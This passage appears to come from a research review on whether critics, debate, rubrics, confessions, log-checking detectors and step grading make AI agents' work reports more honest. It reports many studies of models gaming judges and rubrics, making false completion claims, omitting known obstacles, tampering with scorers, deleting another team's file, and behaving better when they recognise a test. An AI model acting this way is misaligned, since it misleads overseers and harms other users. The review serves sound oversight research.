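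More recent results suggest that a critic helps only under certain conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged stronger models' answers to programming problems and logic puzzles. In three of five pairings, adding a critic reduced the judge's false positive rate by 7.3 to 10 percentage points compared with hearing only from the model that wrote the answer, and the judge did not reject noticeably more correct answers. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them.

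Debate may help human evaluators more than AI judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two AI models, but it did not improve when a single model argued for one answer. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Companies that use AI judges in training can't assume that debate will improve those judges' accuracy as it did for people.

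None of these three studies trained the model whose work the evaluator was judging. They therefore show how much a check can catch before a model adapts to it, but not whether the check reduces overstatement or moves it elsewhere.

### Opponents made training harder to exploit

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) provides early evidence that training models against an opponent can make a judge more accurate. The models debated questions about a story, and the judge could read only the passages of it that they quoted. As the models got better at winning debates, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. When the researchers trained a model to persuade the judge without an opponent, it became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate.

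The models also learned different habits from the two kinds of training. Trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than they had at the start. Lone persuaders quoted less and repeated themselves, with 98% of the quoted material in their second speech coming from their first. The researchers also tested the models with a judge they had not trained against. Debaters that did well with one judge did well with the other (a correlation of 0.98), but for lone persuaders the correlation was 0.51. Much of what the lone persuaders learned may therefore have worked only on the judge they trained against, as we'd expect if approval training fits a model to its evaluator.

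In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether training against a small model could make solutions easier for people to check. They trained one model to play two roles on school mathematics problems. In the helpful role, it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced a small verifier. In the sneaky role, it was rewarded for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier. They kept retraining the verifier on both kinds of solution. As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones.

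So the same process made either honest work easier to check or errors harder to find, depending on which was rewarded. The researchers could tell the two apart only because they knew the right answers, and an evaluator reading an audit brief usually does not. The helpful model was also less accurate than one trained only to be correct. A follow-up, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), avoids this loss of accuracy by leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form. The rewritten solutions have not yet been tested on people.

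Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to current practice. The researchers trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems using only the verdicts of a weaker AI judge, and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. When the model had no opponent, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy rose and then fell. Partway through training, nearly every solution included text written as if by the judge or a critic. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

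In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned the share of the judge's votes that the solution did not. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained directly on correct answers. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak. This matters more than the two-point gain because a developer with no answer key would not know when to stop training.

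It is less clear that the critic itself needs training. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, imitated training by sampling many answers and keeping the one the judge rated highest. This lowered accuracy when the judge worked alone, but not when a critic was added. Selecting the most persuasive critiques as well brought no statistically significant gain. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary experiments that a fixed critic did no better than no critic.

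### False claims can move to the critic

A critic rewarded for persuading a judge also has an incentive to overstate. Kenton and colleagues told their critic to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it only for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. It often conceded early in training but rarely later. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length.

Matters got worse when the researchers weakened the judge. The critic then routinely made up quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate, but the replies also became more aggressive.

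Wells and colleagues (2026) saw much the same thing in a smaller experiment, described in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*. Their critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones, but the solutions still became more accurate. They ran each set-up only once, but their results suggest that a model can improve under a critic that is often dishonest.

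This may be an acceptable tradeoff for someone who reads only the finished solution, because they never see the critic's claims. In work reports, however, false objections can reduce the reward for honesty. If a critic in Cundy and Gleave's scheme persuaded the evaluator to treat 20% of truthful answers as caught lies, telling the truth would earn an average of 0.6 points instead of 1. The evaluator would then have to catch 47% of lies, up from 33%, before honesty scored better than lying.

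One remedy is to check the critic too. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes mathematical proofs and a verifier that looks for errors in them. Adding a second check of whether the reported errors were real greatly reduced the number of invented ones. Wells and colleagues suggest penalising a critic when the other model can show that its objection is spurious. An audit of billing software could apply the same rule by requiring a critic that says files went unread to name them, so that the evaluator can look them up in the log.

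### Most training studies did not measure what the check left out

Only a count of false claims outside the check can separate reduction from displacement. The training experiments so far seldom include one.

| Study | What earned the reward | What the researchers measured beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Cundy and Gleave | Approval from labellers with a lie detector | Lies that the detector missed, but not omissions |
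| Arnesen and colleagues | Convincing a judge of one of two answers | Use of quotations and success with another judge, but not false claims |
| Kirchner and colleagues | A convincing solution with a correct or incorrect final answer, depending on the role | How well people could judge the solutions, but not other false claims |
| Kenton and colleagues | An AI judge's verdict on the final answer | True accuracy, plus examples of misleading claims by both players |
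| Wells and colleagues | An AI judge's verdict on the solution | True accuracy, plus examples of false objections |

In the last two studies, a solution could have the right answer and still include a false statement about how the model reached it. An agent's report on its work consists largely of statements about how it did the work.

### Errors fell overall when a critic could check any claim

*RLAC* (2025) measured claims that nobody had checked during training. A model wrote short biographies, and a critic picked out the facts most likely to be wrong. A program then compared only those facts with Wikipedia. The critic earned a reward if the chosen fact was wrong, and the writer earned one if it was correct. In one version, the biographies averaged about 34 facts before training, and the critic proposed four from each. After training, the researchers scored every fact.

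These are the average numbers of facts per eight-sentence biography for a model with 4 billion parameters:

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 |
| Critic that keeps learning | 21.6 | 4.8 |
| Critic that stays fixed | 17.8 | 3.8 |
| Critic that keeps learning, but random verdicts on its choices | 19.8 | 12.8 |

With the learning critic, errors fell by 60% and the number of correct facts rose. The model can't just have moved its errors to facts the critic didn't select, because the error total includes those facts. This is the best evidence here that a selective check can reduce false claims overall. The last row shows that the critic was useful only because something reliable determined whether it was right.

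With a fixed critic, the model wrote fewer correct facts and fewer wrong ones. *RLAC* treats this as evasion, and the fixed critic did find fewer errors as training went on. But the biographies were no less accurate than those written with the learning critic, since 17.5% of their facts were wrong, compared with 18.3%. The model seems to have become more cautious, which in a work report could mean either fewer false claims or more omissions.

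The set-up probably helped to prevent displacement. The critic could choose any fact, so any part of the biography might be checked, much as an agent that lists its files can't know which one a random check will look up. But the same program judged the facts in training and in the final count, so if the model had learned to make errors that the program can't recognise, the count would have missed them.

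### A fixed checklist gave the clearest sign of displacement

Evaluators often check a fixed list of points, or rubric, instead. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the medical training run with weak and strong AI judges that *Checking the Checkers* described. After the model was trained with the strong judge, judges who used the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without the rubric mostly preferred the original model's.

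*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) breaks this result down. The trained model's score for completeness rose by 1.07 points, while its scores for factual correctness and conciseness fell by 0.85 and 2.91. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a particular medical fact. Longer answers with more claims therefore scored well, and the rubric did little to penalise any false claims they added.

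An audit rubric could have the same effect. If it gives points for mentioning authentication, billing and storage, an agent can earn them by writing about all three. The rubric may not cover whether the rest of the brief is true.

This looks like displacement, since the model improved on what the rubric checked and got worse on other things. But it doesn't prove displacement, because the comparison is between the model before and after training, not between the copies trained with the weak and the strong judge. The copy trained with the strong judge did better on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. That favours stricter checking, but HealthBench also scores answers against rubrics, so it may miss the same problems.

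Mahmoud and colleagues also examined the types of mistakes judges made when they credited criteria the model had not met. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. The most common mistake, at 32.9%, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. A judge making this mistake could credit an agent with reading and testing code that it had only read. Since the mix of mistakes was so similar, the strong judge seems to have reduced them without pushing the model towards a different type.

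Making the checklist less predictable is an easy partial remedy. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30 to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step. For their largest model, this reduced the share of science criteria that the training judge credited and a stronger judge rejected from 37.3% to about 30%. On medical questions, the share fell from 40.4% to between 37% and 39%. The stronger judge's scores on science questions still fell 16 to 18 points from their peak late in training, compared with 21.5 points without the change. Every criterion came from the original list, so the change added no penalty for errors that the list did not cover.

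## Does checking the work or its outcome make reports more accurate?

Models report more accurately when evaluators learn what happened, or when the models are rewarded for admitting a failure. But most of the evidence comes from product advice, impossible tasks and mathematics. Apparently nobody has published a study of how an agent describes unfinished work after being trained on long, feasible tasks with its reports graded against the log. Tests of released models also give conflicting results on whether the newest ones are more honest.

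The remedies here change what the evaluator can see or what the agent gains by telling the truth, rather than making the evaluator more sceptical. The manager in the audit could wait to see whether anyone breaks into the billing software, reward the agent for admitting that it didn't finish, compare the brief with the log, or grade each step of the review separately.

### Judging advice by its consequences

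In *RLHS* (2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, Liang and colleagues tested a way to remove the incentive that led their shopping assistant to say yes.

Under ordinary RLHF, the shopper rates the assistant at the end of the conversation and can only guess whether the product will be any good. A false claim raises the rating by making that guess more optimistic. In RLHS, a language model first simulates what happens after the purchase, and the shopper rates the assistant after finding out whether the product has the feature. The rating therefore no longer depends on a prediction that the assistant can influence.

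Liang and colleagues compared the two methods on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. Ordinary RLHF raised immediate satisfaction but made the advice worse. The models trained with hindsight were more truthful, both on these tasks and on standard tests of truthfulness. In a study with real people, users of the hindsight-trained assistant were more satisfied and more often got what they wanted, although it was trained with only simulated feedback.

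Audits are harder to check by their outcome, because a missed defect is only weak evidence of a false report. In OverclaimBench, agents that touched every file still missed 32.4% of the planted defects, while agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%. If a manager thinks the two kinds of agent are equally common and later learns of a defect that the report left out, the chance that the report's claim of a complete review was false rises only from 50% to 64%.

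A company that penalised only missed defects would punish honest reports of partial work more than false reports of complete work, because agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects. To avoid this, the evaluator has to compare the outcome with what the brief claimed. If the outcome is simulated, the simulator would also need information about defects in files that the agent never opened.

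### Rewarding the admission that a task is impossible

After o3, OpenAI trained GPT-5's reasoning model on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, and rewarded it for saying so. Some were coding tasks that needed a network connection or hardware that was missing. In others, the tools were broken or the request left out something essential. Because the developer knows in advance that nobody can complete such a task, the grader can reject any claim of success as false without reading the log.

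OpenAI's GPT-5 system card gives these rates of deceptive responses:

| Setting | o3 | GPT-5 reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Question about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Ordinary ChatGPT conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% |

The top three rates fell by 64% to 90%, but the rate in ordinary conversations fell by 56%. The tests all involve something missing or broken, as the training tasks did, so the model may have learned to admit only that kind of failure. The rates in ordinary conversations come from an AI monitor that reads the model's reasoning, so they leave out any deception that the reasoning doesn't reveal. The two models also differ in ways other than the impossible tasks, so the table doesn't show how much of each drop those tasks caused.

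In the later card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI reran the tests from the GPT-5 card and added two for deceptive behaviour that its researchers had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking: asking users for unnecessary confirmation, and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. Training against some forms of deception may have pushed the models towards others, but earlier models may have done the same things before anyone looked for them.

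Impossible tasks also leave out the situation that OverclaimBench measures, in which an agent could have finished the review but stopped early. An agent could learn to report a broken tool without learning to report that it skipped 40 files. Developers would also need long, feasible tasks, but they can't know the truthful report for those in advance because it depends on what the agent did.

### Paying separately for a confession

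In a later paper, *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate confession after its answer, listing any ways it had broken its instructions. A judge rewarded the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affected the reward for the answer.

In the audit, an agent might get full marks for a brief that falsely says it opened all 100 files. If it would lose those marks by admitting that it opened only 60, it has a reason not to admit it. If the confession is separate, the agent keeps the marks for the brief whether or not it confesses, and it earns an extra reward for confessing.

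The researchers tested the model in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This figure depends partly on how often the model misbehaved. The model would have confessed to only 56% of its violations if it broke its instructions in 10% of cases, but to 89% if it did so in 40%. Confessions were often honest even before the training, which improved them modestly.

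Asking a model about its work may not be enough to get an accurate report. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that all five frontier models it tested had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Greenblatt, by contrast, found that models usually admitted unfinished work as soon as he asked. Models may admit cheating less readily than unfinished work, or the questions may have differed.

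A confession also doesn't correct the brief, so a manager who reads only the brief will still believe that the agent reviewed everything. The method relies on honesty being the easiest way to earn the confession reward. If the judge can't see the log, a confession that reports no problems could pass as easily as the original claim.

### A detector that reads the log caught most false claims

The most direct remedy is to compare the report with the record of the work. FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, splits a report into checkable claims, compares each with the record up to that point, and gives a verdict with supporting evidence. The researchers used their study of disputed claims to decide what it should check for, such as a test result that belongs to an earlier version of the program.

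They compared it with a simpler method, in which they gave the same model the same report and record and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 of their randomly sampled reports.

| Measure | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 2.2% | 4.2% |
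| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 combines the two kinds of mistake that a detector can make. For unfaithful claims, precision (P) is the share of alarms that were correct and recall (R) is the detection rate. The F1 score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

which is high only if both are high. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent one for faithful claims. FaithDetector scored 88.9% on unfaithful claims and 97.2% on faithful ones, so the average makes it look slightly better at catching false claims than it is. The rates in the table imply that about 480 of the claims were unfaithful, and that FaithDetector missed about 63 of them and wrongly flagged about 42 faithful ones.

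FaithDetector's advantage over the simple request was 12.6 points, with a 95% interval of 9.7 to 15.5. Both methods had the same access to the record, so access alone doesn't explain the difference. A capable model with the whole record still missed two in five unfaithful claims when it had no guidance on what to look for. The comparison doesn't show which part of the guidance mattered, because FaithDetector also had a more structured procedure.

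In the audit model, a detection rate of 87% would remove most of the incentive to lie. Suppose an agent can either tell the truth or claim to have finished everything. If a caught claim earns nothing, lying earns more than telling the truth only when the agent has done less than 13% of the work. With the experts in *EduPanel* doing the checking, that threshold is 56%. If the agent instead loses a point when caught, lying never earns more at the 87% detection rate. This calculation assumes that the detector catches every agent's false claims equally often, which training could change.

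### What the detector needs, and what it can't see

FaithDetector needs a complete record that the agent can't alter. Even a full transcript doesn't always show whether a claim is true. Yang and colleagues left 56 disputed claims out of their classification because the records didn't show what state the work was in.

The detector also needs a standard for how much evidence is enough. In one session, an agent ran a command that installs software packages and reported that this had created a file. The human annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file. FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had not checked that the file was there. Rewarding agents based on such verdicts could lead them to run needless checks just to prove what they had done.

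A bigger problem is that FaithDetector checks what a report states, so it can find fewer false claims in a report that states less. A developer who rewarded the absence of false claims would treat Grok-4.6 as the most honest model tested on OverclaimBench, even though it did not disclose most of the gaps in its work there.

Yang and colleagues therefore propose scoring the report separately from the work, and testing the scoring method on three reports of the same work. One would overstate the work, one would be accurate, and one would be so cautious that it left out real progress. All three should get the same credit for the task, but only the accurate one should get a high score for reporting. In one session, an agent claimed to have added a tooltip in seven places, but one of the seven was unfinished. An accurate correction would say that six were finished and one was not. Withdrawing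 the whole claim would also avoid a falsehood, but would tell the user less.

Yang and colleagues did not train a model on FaithDetector's verdicts, and they warn that doing so might teach agents to evade it. They cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts what an agent's tools will return. During training it learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate. Cundy and Gleave's experiment with lie detectors points to the same risk. Their detector looks for signs of lying in the model's internal activity, which an agent can learn to hide. FaithDetector has the advantage of looking for evidence in the log, because an agent can't change which files it opened.

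Developers can also use a detector without training on it. It could check each report before delivery and return discrepancies to the agent, or flag claims for a person to check. In one example from Yang and colleagues, a software plugin passed a short test with a stand-in for the real program. The agent told the user that the plugin should now start normally, but it hung on the next attempt. It would have been better to report that the plugin had passed the limited test and that nobody had yet tried it in the real program.

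### Grading each step separately

Grading each step of a run separately can avoid reinforcing a false sentence just because the rest of the work was good.

The best-known tests come from mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared training on final answers with training on the reasoning steps. Both methods produced about the same number of right answers, but getting correct reasoning required either step-by-step grades or a reward model that imitated them. The paper's best method left faulty reasoning in 3.4% of the solutions with a correct answer, down from 14.0% in the best earlier work.

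A solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning resembles an audit that finds the main flaws but misdescribes how the agent looked for them, because checking the result catches neither error. The 3.4% figure is therefore relevant to work reports, but the model was solving short problems and had no log that its account could contradict.

OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used about 800,000 human judgments of single steps to train a reward model for harder problems. When this model chose from many solutions to each problem, its choice was correct for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers. The researchers used the step-trained reward model only to choose between solutions, so the result doesn't show how a model trained to score well on it would behave.

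An agent can also use one step to make a later one look good. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by rewarding each step for how promising it seems to an overseer, without passing back any reward from later steps. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write weak tests that a faulty program could pass. MONA removed this incentive because later success no longer counted towards the reward for writing the tests.

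Step-level grading has its own gap for work reports, because an unopened file isn't a step and so can't be marked down. An agent could earn full marks for carefully reading 60 files and then lose only one mark for claiming it read 100. To catch the false claim, the evaluator would have to grade the report as a separate step and compare it with the log, so the method would depend on the kind of check that FaithDetector performs.

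### OpenAI's latest models leave out more known obstacles

Developers had several of these methods well before the 2026 models came out. It is hard to tell whether reporting has improved since then from the companies' system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. In its cards for the Claude 5 models, Anthropic scores "false completion claims", and in its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding sessions, as Smyth and colleagues point out. Both companies therefore treat overclaiming as a separate fault.

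In OpenAI's most recent comparison, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes this from the overview of the models' card and argues that even similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because more capable models present a harder problem.

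*What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) cites a news report that Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures in OpenAI's tests. Owen notes that the headline doesn't identify what Astra was compared with. Without the underlying rates, "twice as likely" could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 30% to 60%.

The tests also change between releases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, has sections on coding deception and a broken search tool, while OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has one on "blocker deception". Scores from differently designed tests don't show a trend, even when the same company runs them, so a fair comparison requires running the old and new models on the same test.

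The GPT-6.2 result is still informative because a company has little reason to exaggerate a fault in its own product. It concerns omissions, which a reward for avoiding false statements would do little to prevent. But OpenAI doesn't attribute the change to any part of the training, so the result isn't evidence that a stricter check made the model replace overclaims with omissions.

### The report of less cheating compares companies

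In early December 2026, several news sites reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less. One report was InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* ("OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents cheat much less than competitors", 2026). The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the AI security company Gray Swan.

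Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each variant runs five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it shouldn't. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

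| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Astra's score is what a model would get by cheating in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places.

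This is good evidence that models differ greatly on one set of tasks. But it compares companies, and doesn't show that either company's new models cheat less than its old ones. New models didn't all do well either. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated 23 times as often as Astra, even though Gray Swan's reports on Astra and the two Gemini 4 models appeared within a week of each other in November.

### A model can cheat rarely and still mislead

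On OverclaimBench, the three GPT-5.6 models misled the reader in 205 of their 219 incomplete reviews (93.6%). This does not necessarily contradict Gray Swan's ranking, which puts OpenAI at the top, because the two results cover different behaviour and different models, and use different denominators.

| Test | Models | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Cheating during a run | 0.8% and 1.1% of runs |
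| OpenAI's system card | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Omitting known obstacles from a report | More often than GPT-6 Astra |
| Smyth and colleagues | GPT-5.6-luna, terra and sol | Claiming a complete review or hiding the gap | 93.6% of incomplete reviews |

Differences in behaviour probably matter most. An agent that opens 60 files and claims to have opened 100 has made a false report, but it hasn't tampered with a scorer or deleted anyone's files, and it may never have cheated in Gray Swan's sense. OpenAI's finding about GPT-6.2 supports this explanation, because Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test but was more likely than its predecessor to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

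Different denominators explain only part of the gap between Smyth and colleagues' 93.6% and Gray Swan's rates. The 93.6% excludes the 81 reviews in which a GPT-5.6 model touched every file. As a share of all 300 reviews, the figure is 68.3%, which is a better comparison with Gray Swan's rates but still very high.

GPT-6.2 may also report more accurately than GPT-5.6 did. Only running GPT-6.2 on OverclaimBench would show whether it does. OpenAI's comparison doesn't show this, because it used GPT-6 Astra as the reference instead of GPT-5.6.

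Small changes to a test can also greatly affect the rates. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection, since 34% of agents cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject it. An agent tested alone may therefore behave much better than the same agent in a team.

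Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested this by adding a sentence to a task that tempts agents to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and these figures come from a single task.

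The same post shows how much a ranking depends on the test. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tied at 4.1% in Gray Swan's evaluation, but on the benchmark peralice was helping to develop, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Even so, peralice thought the two models lied and overclaimed about equally often.

Several of Fable 5.2's false accounts almost went unnoticed. An automatic grader had marked some of its runs as cheating, but peralice skimmed them and at first blamed bugs in the grader, because the model's description of its solution suggested nothing was wrong. A closer look at the code showed that the solutions used different numbers from those the model had reported, which changed what the solutions did.
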